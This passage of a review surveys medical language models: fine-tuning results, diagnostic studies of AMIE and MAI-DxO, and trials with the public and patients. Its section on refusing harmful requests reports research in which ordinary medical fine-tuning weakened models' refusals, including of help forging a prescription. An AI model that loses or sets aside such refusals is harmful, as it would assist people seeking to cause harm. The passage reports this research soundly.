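HuatuoGPT-3-27B also beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.5, on HealthBench Professional. But GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions, with 64.4 to HuatuoGPT-3-27B's 48.1.

The gains on HealthBench probably overstate the improvement in medical ability. Training scored answers against a list of points, as HealthBench does, so the models were trained to give the kind of answer that scores well there. HealthBench Professional adjusts for length, so longer answers alone don't explain the gains. Its grader is also a different model from the one Chen and colleagues imitated in training.

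This objection applies less to the exam results. Training included questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, which would help with the format, but the gains of 7 to 10 points on MedXpertQA are much larger than the 1.6 points Jeong and colleagues found after fine-tuning. HuatuoGPT-3 is good evidence that medical training can still improve a modern general model.

### Why medical training often adds so little

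One explanation is that the base models had already been trained on most of the material. Nearly all the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study were trained on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. Public datasets used to pretrain general models often include PubMed text too. Training on the same articles again would add little. This is consistent with the larger gains in German, where the new text was less likely to have been in the pretraining data.

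*BRIDGE* (2025), a comparison of 95 models on clinical text, attributes the poor results of many medical models partly to outdated base models and partly to training on research papers instead of patient records. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and gaps, unlike research papers, which are written in full sentences for strangers. The study found notable gains for HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, an earlier model whose developers also used reinforcement learning.

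Narrow training can also damage a model's existing skills. Every update changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, and training on research papers does not reinforce following instructions or stating that a fact is missing. This would explain why exam scores could rise while models produced made-up codes, repeated themselves or answered in the wrong format. Med-PaLM avoided this risk because its soft prompt left the base model's weights unchanged.

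Medical training does not always cause this damage. BioMistral-7B-DARE, the only model that improved on all of Dada and colleagues' tasks, was made by merging models. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* also reports no serious loss of general skills in its merged models. HuatuoGPT-3 was trained with rewards for complete answers to realistic questions, so its training involved using medical knowledge as well as recalling it.

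### The case for small, local models

A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or does not want to, needs a model that fits on its own computers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes and those of a 24-billion-parameter model take up 48, so the smaller model can run on much cheaper hardware.

Medical training can partly make up for a model's smaller size. In German, the original Qwen2.5-7B won 9% of its comparisons with Mistral-Small-24B, and the adapted version won 31%. In the November study, the training raised Qwen2.5-7B's preference score against the general Qwen2.5-14B from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean the two were equal. These gains could help a hospital that can't run a larger model. They don't show that small models benefit more from the training, because the larger models had no extra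 German medical text.

Adapting the smallest models takes far less computing power for each point gained, but their final scores are lower. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* suggests 3 to 7 billion parameters as a reasonable compromise.

The training method also affects how much computation is needed. Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini (2026) estimate in *Thesis Proposal* that, for a model with 1 billion parameters, continued pretraining on 2.4 billion words takes about 600 times as much computation as instruction tuning on 4 million. A hospital with a narrow task, such as finding drug names in notes, might reasonably try instruction tuning first.

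General models improve quickly, but a medical model is still built on the base its developers chose. Before adopting a medical model, a hospital should compare it with its base and with the newest general model of the same size. The hospital could also give that general model a search tool for medical guidelines, which would be easier to keep up to date than a fine-tuned model.

### Refusing harmful requests

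Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with forging a prescription. Further training can weaken this tendency to refuse, even if the training data contains no harmful examples. Medical fine-tuning rewards a model for answering every question and rarely, if ever, for refusing one.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on MedQA substantially weakened Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal of harmful requests on three standard tests. The paper's own method, which protects the patterns inside the model that are linked to refusal, preserved more of the refusals but gave slightly lower accuracy on the task.

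The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a run in which a model fine-tuned on MedQA complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests. In separate runs, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% before fine-tuning and with 53% to 84% after fine-tuning on general instructions or programming tasks. Exam questions may weaken refusal less than broader instructions do, perhaps because the answers are so short, but the result from *RefusalGuard* shows that fine-tuning on them is not reliably safe. In the models that had stopped refusing, a simple classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal vectors, so fine-tuning had left that information in place but broken its link to refusal.

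Finished medical models vary just as much in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their base models as controllers for a care robot and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs, and the result for MedGemma depended on its size. Developers can evidently keep a model safe during medical training, but only if they plan for it.

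The base model's safety training may not cover medical risks in the first place. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) prints the replies of four general-purpose models to two improper health care requests. The models tended to answer the milder request with a caution and to comply with the more dangerous one. The researchers improved this behavior by training the models on preferences between safer and less safe answers.

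Developers can also use a separate filter to screen requests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested such filters, along with general and medical models, on realistic high-risk medical questions, and each failed in different ways. A developer who adds medical training to a general model therefore can't rely on the original safety results and has to test the finished system again, including on medical requests.

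## Diagnosis of written cases and in simulated consultations

Researchers test diagnosis more directly when they describe a patient and ask a model to name the disease without answer choices. A medical model from Google listed the right disease for 59% of very difficult published cases, well ahead of doctors working without help. Google also trained a version to question patients, and it diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors in text consultations with actors playing patients. Newer general models score even higher on published cases without separate medical training.

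### Difficult cases from a medical journal

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an expert works towards a diagnosis from a patient's history and first test results. Each record then gives the final diagnosis. The cases are unusually hard but contain enough clues for a specialist to solve them.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on 302 of these cases. Like Med-PaLM 2, AMIE is built on PaLM 2. The team fine-tuned it on much the same medical questions, as well as summaries of hospital notes and 218 conversations between doctors and patients, each with a known diagnosis. The fine-tuning data included none of the journal's cases.

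Twenty US doctors in general internal medicine worked on the same cases, two to a case. Each doctor first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One of the pair then revised their list with search engines and other reference works, and the other revised theirs with AMIE and, if they wished, the same resources. A specialist who knew the final diagnosis judged all the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

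| List written by | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE alone did best, even though it had only the text of each case and the doctors could also see images and tables. The doctors' unaided lists had a median of six diagnoses. AMIE's accuracy was about the same when the team counted only as many of its suggestions as the doctor had made, so longer lists don't explain its lead.

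AMIE helped the doctors more than search did. With AMIE, 73 lists of possible diagnoses gained the correct one and 11 lost it, compared with 37 and 12 with search. However, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first about equally often with either, so AMIE helped mainly by adding possibilities they had missed.

Doctors with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone. In interviews, some said they had stuck to their first ideas, their follow-up questions could mislead the model, and they wanted it to flag uncertain answers. The team warned the doctors not to ask about facts missing from the case, because a pilot study had suggested that AMIE might make them up.

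PaLM 2's pretraining data may have included some of the published cases. On the 56 cases that did not overlap with that data, AMIE's top-10 accuracy was 55.4%. Memorization therefore probably explains little of its score, though with so few cases the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

The study has no results for PaLM 2 without medical training, so it doesn't show how much that training contributed. It does compare AMIE with GPT-4, a general model, on 70 of the cases. AMIE was more likely to include the correct diagnosis when two or more of each model's top suggestions were counted. GPT-4 was slightly more likely to put it first, but chance could explain that difference. Med-PaLM 2 judged whether each suggestion matched the true diagnosis, and the results were similar when GPT-4 or AMIE was the judge.

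### Why reported accuracy runs from 25% to 97.8%

Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies covering 4,762 cases. Among the studies that measured how often a model's main diagnosis was correct, the best model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 97.8%. Both figures were for GPT-4, so the difference must come mainly from the cases and how researchers scored them.

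| Cases | Number | Best model | Model correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare inflammatory diseases | 40 | GPT-4 | 25% | 47.5% |
| Emergency patients' records | 40 | GPT-3.5 | 40% | 47% |
| Common complaints, written by researchers | 30 | GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 93.3% |
| Complex internal medicine | 52 | GPT-4 | 60% | 50% |
| Glaucoma | 11 | GPT-3.5 | 72.7% | 66.6% |
| General health conditions | 45 | GPT-4 | 97.8% | 91.1% |

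Doctors also found some sets of cases much harder than others. GPT-4 diagnosed 10 of the 40 rare disease cases correctly, and the doctor in that study got fewer than half right. On the general conditions, GPT-4 got 44 of 45 right and the doctors were nearly as accurate. A model's percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the doctors' score on the same cases.

Small samples add to the spread in results. The 72.7% for glaucoma represents eight of 11 cases, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 39% to 94%. The doctors' experience also varied, from trainees to experts with more than 30 years in the field.

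Shan and colleagues combined 18 of the studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise results. Doctors were more accurate overall, and they had the higher score in 13 of the 18. But the studies disagreed far more than chance would allow. The usual measure of this is

I² = (Q − (n − 1)) ÷ Q

where n is the number of studies and Q measures how far their results lie from the average. If only chance separated the 18 studies, Q would be about 17. The reported I² of 77% implies a Q of about 74. The average therefore combines quite different tasks and can't serve as an estimate of how accurate language models are in general.

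The reviewers judged 20 of the 30 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the diagnoses were already known. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the doctors' overall lead was largely over general models from 2023 and 2024.

Newer general models do much better on some written cases. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that GPT-5 gave the correct final diagnosis in 96.7% of cases in English and 89.7% in Polish. Two older general models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, scored about 80% in English. The medical models Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM did worse than all three. These medical models showed no advantage in diagnosis, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

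### What a written case leaves out

A vignette gives the model facts that a patient might not mention, such as the aching jaw of a 72-year-old woman with a headache. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would have such a concise and complete report when a patient first arrives.

A model's accuracy in conversation depends on whether it obtains the decisive fact:

accuracy = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀

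Here q is the share of conversations in which the model obtains the fact, a₁ is its accuracy with the fact, and a₀ is its accuracy without it. Suppose a model recognises giant cell arteritis in 90% of cases that mention jaw pain and 20% of those that don't. If it asks about the jaw in half of its conversations, its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%, compared with 90% on complete vignettes.

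CRAFT-MD, which Johri and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, tests models in simulated consultations. An AI model plays a patient, and the model under test has to ask for the facts before it makes a diagnosis. Researchers can then compare the result with the same model's accuracy on the full written case to measure how much accuracy it loses in conversation. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* lists three abilities that CRAFT-MD assesses: leading a clinical conversation, collecting a complete history and making an accurate diagnosis.

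Another team applied the method to questions from neurosurgery board examinations. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports that diagnostic accuracy fell when conversations replaced complete written cases. The team attributes the drop to the need to gather information that the written cases supply. Simulated patients may even make the task too easy, because many real patients are worried or in pain and answer questions less clearly than a program does.

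Missing information also affected recent general models in a study of outpatients with low back pain, *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*. The models' average scores for differential diagnosis were 1.27 and 1.34 when they had only the patient's main complaint, and rose to 2.02 and 2.03 in the second phase. Infections were especially hard to identify from the complaint alone.

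HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which leading models named the final diagnosis with high accuracy but did worse at producing a differential. Accuracy on the final diagnosis can therefore hide a weakness in the differential, which doctors need earlier, when they decide what to ask and which tests to order.

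### How Google trained AMIE to question patients

Med-PaLM and ChatDoctor were both trained on single replies. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that Google trained to hold a whole consultation. Several of the researchers had worked on Med-PaLM.

They fine-tuned PaLM 2 on four kinds of existing material:

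- 11,450 MedQA exam questions, 191 of them with reasoning written by clinicians
- 64 long answers to the public's health questions
- 65 summaries that clinicians wrote of notes from intensive care patients' records
- 89,027 transcripts of visits to doctors in the United States

The transcripts averaged about 150 turns and covered 168 conditions and reasons for visits. They were real conversations, but they contained interruptions, slang and references to things that only the people in the room could see. They also missed many diseases. The team therefore had AMIE generate additional consultations by talking to copies of itself, a method called self-play:

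1. For a chosen disease, a search engine finds 60 passages about typical patients, symptoms and treatment. PaLM 2 removes the irrelevant ones, and AMIE uses the rest to write a patient's case.
2. One copy of AMIE plays the patient and another plays the doctor. A third decides when the conversation has reached its natural end.
3. A fourth copy, which knows the true diagnosis, criticises the doctor's performance.
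4. The doctor copy starts again with the same patient and tries to apply the criticism. It does this twice.
5. The team discards conversations that failed to produce an accurate differential, and fine-tunes AMIE on the others.

The improved model then goes through the process again. Each round produced four conversations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones:

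613 × 4 + 4,617 × 2 = 11,686.

This training addressed two weaknesses in ChatDoctor's data by using simulated consultations that each had several turns and a known diagnosis to check the result against. But the simulated patients were simpler than real ones. They were instructed to answer truthfully, and the team required every conversation to reach a diagnosis and a plan, which isn't always realistic in an online chat.

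AMIE also produces each reply to a patient in three steps. It first summarizes the facts, drafts a differential diagnosis and notes what information is missing. It then writes a reply, usually with further questions, and finally checks the reply for errors, repetition and lack of empathy. Its results therefore reflect both its medical training and this procedure.

### AMIE and doctors with patient-actors

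Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in a version of the practical examination that medical schools use. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios, 75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from Britain. The scenarios included heart, lung, digestive and neurological diseases, but not pediatrics or psychiatry.

Each simulated patient had two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. The actors playing the patients did not know which was which. Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each submitted three to ten possible diagnoses and a care plan. Three specialists rated each consultation without knowing its source, and a diagnosis counted as correct if most of them judged that it matched or was closely related to the true one.

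AMIE's top-k accuracy was significantly higher than the doctors' for every k from 1 to 10. The *Nature* paper plots these results as curves and gives p-values (0.0017 for the first diagnosis and 0.0003 or less for longer lists) but not exact percentages. AMIE always gave ten diagnoses, while the doctors averaged 5.36. The extra diagnoses would help AMIE on long lists but could not account for its lead in the first three places.

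The specialists rated AMIE significantly better on 30 of 32 points, including the quality of its diagnoses and plans. The two exceptions were whether it recommended the right level of further care and whether it avoided making things up. The actors rated it better on 25 of 26 points, such as politeness and listening, and found no significant difference in acknowledging mistakes.

AMIE was about as good as the doctors at gathering facts, but better at interpreting them. When given transcripts of the doctors' conversations, it diagnosed about as accurately as it did from its own conversations, and more accurately than the doctors did. Both AMIE and the doctors usually had the necessary information within the first ten turns. A clinic might get much of the same benefit by having doctors interview patients and giving the model the transcripts.

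The format put the doctors at a disadvantage. Most are more used to seeing patients in person or speaking to them by phone or video than to typing in a live chat. They had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE was trained specifically for this kind of conversation. They also could not use tone of voice or body language. AMIE's replies were much longer and better organised, which Tu and colleagues think may partly explain its higher ratings for empathy.

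Actors following a script are also easier to interview than many patients. In a separate simulation, AMIE handled patients with a range of personalities but was less accurate with those who had poor English.

Only ten of the 159 scenarios were mainly about patients with no new worrying disease. In primary care, most of a doctor's work is ruling disease out, and a model that suggests serious illness too readily would raise many false alarms. The study had too few such patients to measure reliably how often AMIE would raise such false alarms.

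The study also compared AMIE only with doctors, not with PaLM 2 using the same three-step procedure. Automated ratings showed that criticism from the fourth copy improved the simulated conversations, but they didn't measure how much of AMIE's diagnostic accuracy came from fine-tuning.

### Later versions of AMIE

Google has since relied more on instructions and outside documents to give AMIE its abilities. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a version that follows patients over several visits. It uses Gemini, a general model that accepts very long inputs, and adds relevant treatment guidelines and drug references to the input before the model reasons through a plan. Google can update the system's medical knowledge by changing these documents, without retraining. Google compared this version with 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios, again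 with actors playing the patients.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes another version that can request and interpret medical images and documents during a conversation. In a similar examination with actors, it matched or surpassed primary care doctors on the main measures.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), in which AMIE talked to real patients at a clinic, reports that Google still used simulated conversations, along with feedback from clinical experts, to align the system. AMIE also still chooses its questions based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information it lacks. It has therefore moved away from the approach of Med-PaLM 2, whose medical adaptation was mostly fine-tuning on exam questions, but it is still more than a general model with a short prompt.

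### General models on published cases

Early general-purpose models did worse than AMIE on the journal's cases. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (2024), Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 75 consecutive cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The model listed the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases and among its first three in 42%.

OpenAI trained o1-preview, a general model, to reason at length before answering. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports o1-preview's results on 143 of the journal's cases. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and put it first in 52%. AMIE's figures were 59.1% and 29.2%, though the cases and raters were different. On 70 cases that another team had already given to GPT-4, o1-preview suggested the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time,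 compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

The researchers also checked whether o1-preview might have memorized the cases. It was right in 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.59). But judging from these percentages, the second group had only about 34 cases, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage from memorization.

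Two studies used cases that had not been edited for a journal. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients. They tested its diagnoses at three points, from arrival to hospital admission, and found that it matched and often outperformed doctors. The model worked from facts that staff had already recorded, so the study didn't test whether it could obtain them from a patient.

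The other study, *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), introduced Dr. CaBot, a system that writes and presents a full discussion of a case as an expert would. It identified the working diagnosis from referral notes alone for 50 of 72 patients from a US national programme on undiagnosed diseases. Doctors who read differentials for published cases misjudged whether CaBot or a doctor had written them in 46 of 62 trials. A convincing style is useful in teaching, but it also means that doctors can't rely on an explanation's style to spot a mistake.

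### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis system

Microsoft used the journal's cases to test how a system gathers evidence as well as how it interprets it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes SDBench, which turns 304 published cases into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or model asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. The score includes the estimated cost of the tests, because a system could otherwise improve its accuracy by ordering every test.

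Microsoft's MAI-DxO directs an existing general model and needs no medical fine-tuning. It has the model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge one another and consider costs. The paper compares MAI-DxO with OpenAI's general model o3 used alone.

| System | Correct diagnosis | Average estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, lower spending | 79.9% | $2,397 |
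| MAI-DxO, higher spending | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With lower spending, MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 alone, but its tests cost 69% less. Higher spending raised accuracy by 5.6 points for an extra $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and what doctors can do about it. Across models from several companies, the panel method raised accuracy by an average of 11 points.

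The 21 American and British doctors in the study diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly. King and Nori (2025) announced for Microsoft, in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the system was more than four times as accurate. But o3 alone was almost four times as accurate as the doctors, so most of the lead came from the general model rather than Microsoft's additions.

### How the doctors' conditions affected the comparison

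The comparison drew criticism for the rules the doctors had to follow. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they could not consult colleagues or use search engines, textbooks or AI. All were generalists, although a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists. Mind Matters (2025) reports that Dominic Ng, a doctor, argued that Microsoft had set up the test in its system's favour.

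Doctors allowed to search might find the published answers, since the cases are online, but banning searches also removes resources that doctors use every day. The score of 19.9% therefore reflects generalists working alone from memory, and is little evidence of what a hospital team would achieve.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft changed the comparison in a new version of the study, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main figures.

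| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, doctors with textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% |
| US emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

With access to references, the doctors' accuracy rose by 14 percentage points, and the system went from being nearly four times as accurate as they were to 2.3 times as accurate. The ban on references therefore explains only part of the original result. As Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the new study still compared the system with generalists working alone. Access to specialists and colleagues might narrow the gap further.

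Сизов reports that Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger base models. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), Microsoft's panel method brought only limited gains in emergency cases.

The emergency results are probably more relevant to ordinary practice than the journal cases, but they also come from a simulation in which the answer is already on record. Begeek reports that Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with those of the treating doctors.

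## Trials with members of the public and with patients

No published trial appears to have tested Med-PaLM or ChatDoctor with patients. The evidence on how people fare with medical chatbots comes mainly from three studies of other systems: an Oxford experiment with members of the public, a Google study in the Fitbit app, and another Google study at a clinic in Boston. All three used general models without medical fine-tuning, so they can't show whether fine-tuning helps patients.

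In the Oxford experiment, the models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in about a third of cases, less often than people who relied on their usual sources, such as a search engine. At the Boston clinic, the system led the interview and doctors made the decisions. The correct diagnosis was usually on the system's list, but the study had no control group, so it could not show whether patients benefited.

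### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested whether a chatbot helps people work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

The team randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. The team chose Llama 3 partly because developers are likely to build medical models from it, but the version tested had no medical training.

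Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday situations. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario contained more detail than necessary, so participants had to decide which facts mattered. They then answered two questions:

- **What care do you need?** The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed unanimously on the right one for each scenario.
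- **Which medical conditions did you consider?** Four other doctors had each listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition from their combined list.

Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and the team collected 600 responses per group. Nature Asia's press release, *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), wrongly gives ten scenarios per person. The team also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

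| | Relevant condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | About 43% |

The paper plots the share of the control group who named a relevant condition but doesn't state the figure. It reports that the controls' odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If 34.5% of chatbot users named one, their odds were 0.345 ÷ 0.655 = 0.53, so the controls' odds would be 0.93, which corresponds to 48%. The controls were also 1.57 times as likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that doctors had marked as red flags.

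The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Of the 2,400 responses, 43.0% were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The models themselves were not especially good at this second task. GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%.

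People who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions. Approval from laypeople, such as the high helpfulness ratings for Med-PaLM's answers, is therefore weak evidence that people make better decisions with a chatbot.

### Where the right answer got lost

A user's accuracy depends on what the model says and on what the user does with it:

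user's accuracy = m × k + (1 − m) × s

Here m is the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, k is the share of those in which the user includes one in the final answer, and s is the share in which the user names one when the model has not.

In conversations with participants, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%, an average of about 69%. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, so when a model mentioned one, participants included it in their answer at most about half the time. That share was even lower if some participants thought of a relevant condition without the model's help.

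The drop from 95% to about a third therefore had two causes. Roughly 26 percentage points were lost because in some conversations the model never mentioned a relevant condition, although it nearly always did when given the full scenario. At least 34 more were lost because users left out of their answers a relevant condition the model had mentioned.

Users had little help in choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than by picking at random from those suggestions.

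Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One user whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Small differences in wording could change the advice. Two people given the scenario about bleeding around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of this kind of bleeding. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started.

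The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One reply recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Some users made the task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Others trusted the model because its answers sounded confident. A few corrected the model's mistakes, including one who corrected Llama 3's misinterpretation of kidney stone symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

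### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants to test whether simulated patients, like those in CRAFT-MD, can stand in for real people. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. It then consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions.

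The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, nearly twice the rate for real people, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult, which makes its overestimate harder to correct than a uniform one. The simulated and human scores were unrelated for conditions and only weakly related for the course of action.

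One reason is that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Real people given the same scenario varied much more. GPT-4o also keeps its medical knowledge when it plays a patient, so it may have reported the important symptoms more reliably than someone who didn't know they mattered. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor from the research team adds that patients misunderstand explanations and ask questions in an unpredictable order.

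Scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. The team picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly in the matching scenario.

### Older models and invented illnesses

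The most obvious objection to the study is that its three models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best. Bean and colleagues accept that newer or medically fine-tuned models would probably score higher on medical tests, but they doubt that this would necessarily help users, because the models in their study already recognised the conditions almost every time. The study doesn't rule out that a better model could help by asking more questions or explaining its advice more clearly.

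Newer models may also be better at judging urgency, where the 2024 models had more room to improve. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose the right level of urgency in 70.1% of cases when they could answer naturally, and in 63.6% when they had to reply with a single letter even if they would normally ask a question first. Bean and colleagues also used multiple choice when they tested the models alone, so their figure of 56.3% may understate what the models could do. However, the newer study had no human users, so it doesn't show whether people would follow the better advice.

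The participants' illnesses were also invented. A person with real chest pain has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully than someone earning £2.25 for a study. Real patients can answer questions about their symptoms that a written scenario doesn't cover. But they have to notice and describe those symptoms without a text written by doctors, perhaps while frightened or in pain, so it isn't clear whether they would do better or worse overall. The scenarios mostly covered common conditions, and chatbots might be more useful for rare ones that people can't easily find with a search engine.

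No one appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment using 2026 models. The closest large study involves people with real symptoms, but it measures something different.

### When the model leads the interview

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, and differed only in their instructions. The basic version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions doctors ask about a symptom, such as when it began, where it is and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

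After their conversations, 1,228 people reported a diagnosis from a health professional. Doctors examined 517 of these cases and judged whether the correct diagnosis was among the model's first five suggestions. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic one, and the improvement was statistically significant for each. Accuracy was 77.5% for the versions with standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

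This supports one explanation of the Oxford result. Many people leave out important facts, and a model can recover some of them by asking. Simple instructions were enough to make it ask, without any medical fine-tuning.

The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those that doctors wrote from the same transcripts (odds ratio 2.56). But the doctors could not ask their own questions, so this compares how well each interpreted an interview that the chatbot had conducted. When the doctors felt confident in their lists, they did about as well as the chatbot.

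The diagnoses used as the standard were self-reported, and only 9% of participants supplied one. The study had no group without a chatbot. It shows how to get more information into the model, and it measured whether the model's list was right. It did not measure whether users understood the list or used it to choose suitable care.

### AMIE at a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE outperformed primary care doctors in text consultations with actors before researchers tried it with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, posted in March 2026, describes AMIE's use at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. *The Lancet* published it in October 2026.

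This version of AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions for each phase of the conversation and, unlike the first version, had no medical fine-tuning. Halfway through the study, the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow.

Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE interviewed each patient and summarized the patient's account so that the patient could correct any errors. It then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic sent the doctor a transcript and a summary.

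The study enrolled only adults who already attended the clinic, had English as their main language and had a computer, since the supervision system did not work on phones. Staff had already determined that none needed emergency care. The study excluded people who were known to be pregnant or wanted help with their mental health. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but participants tended to be younger.

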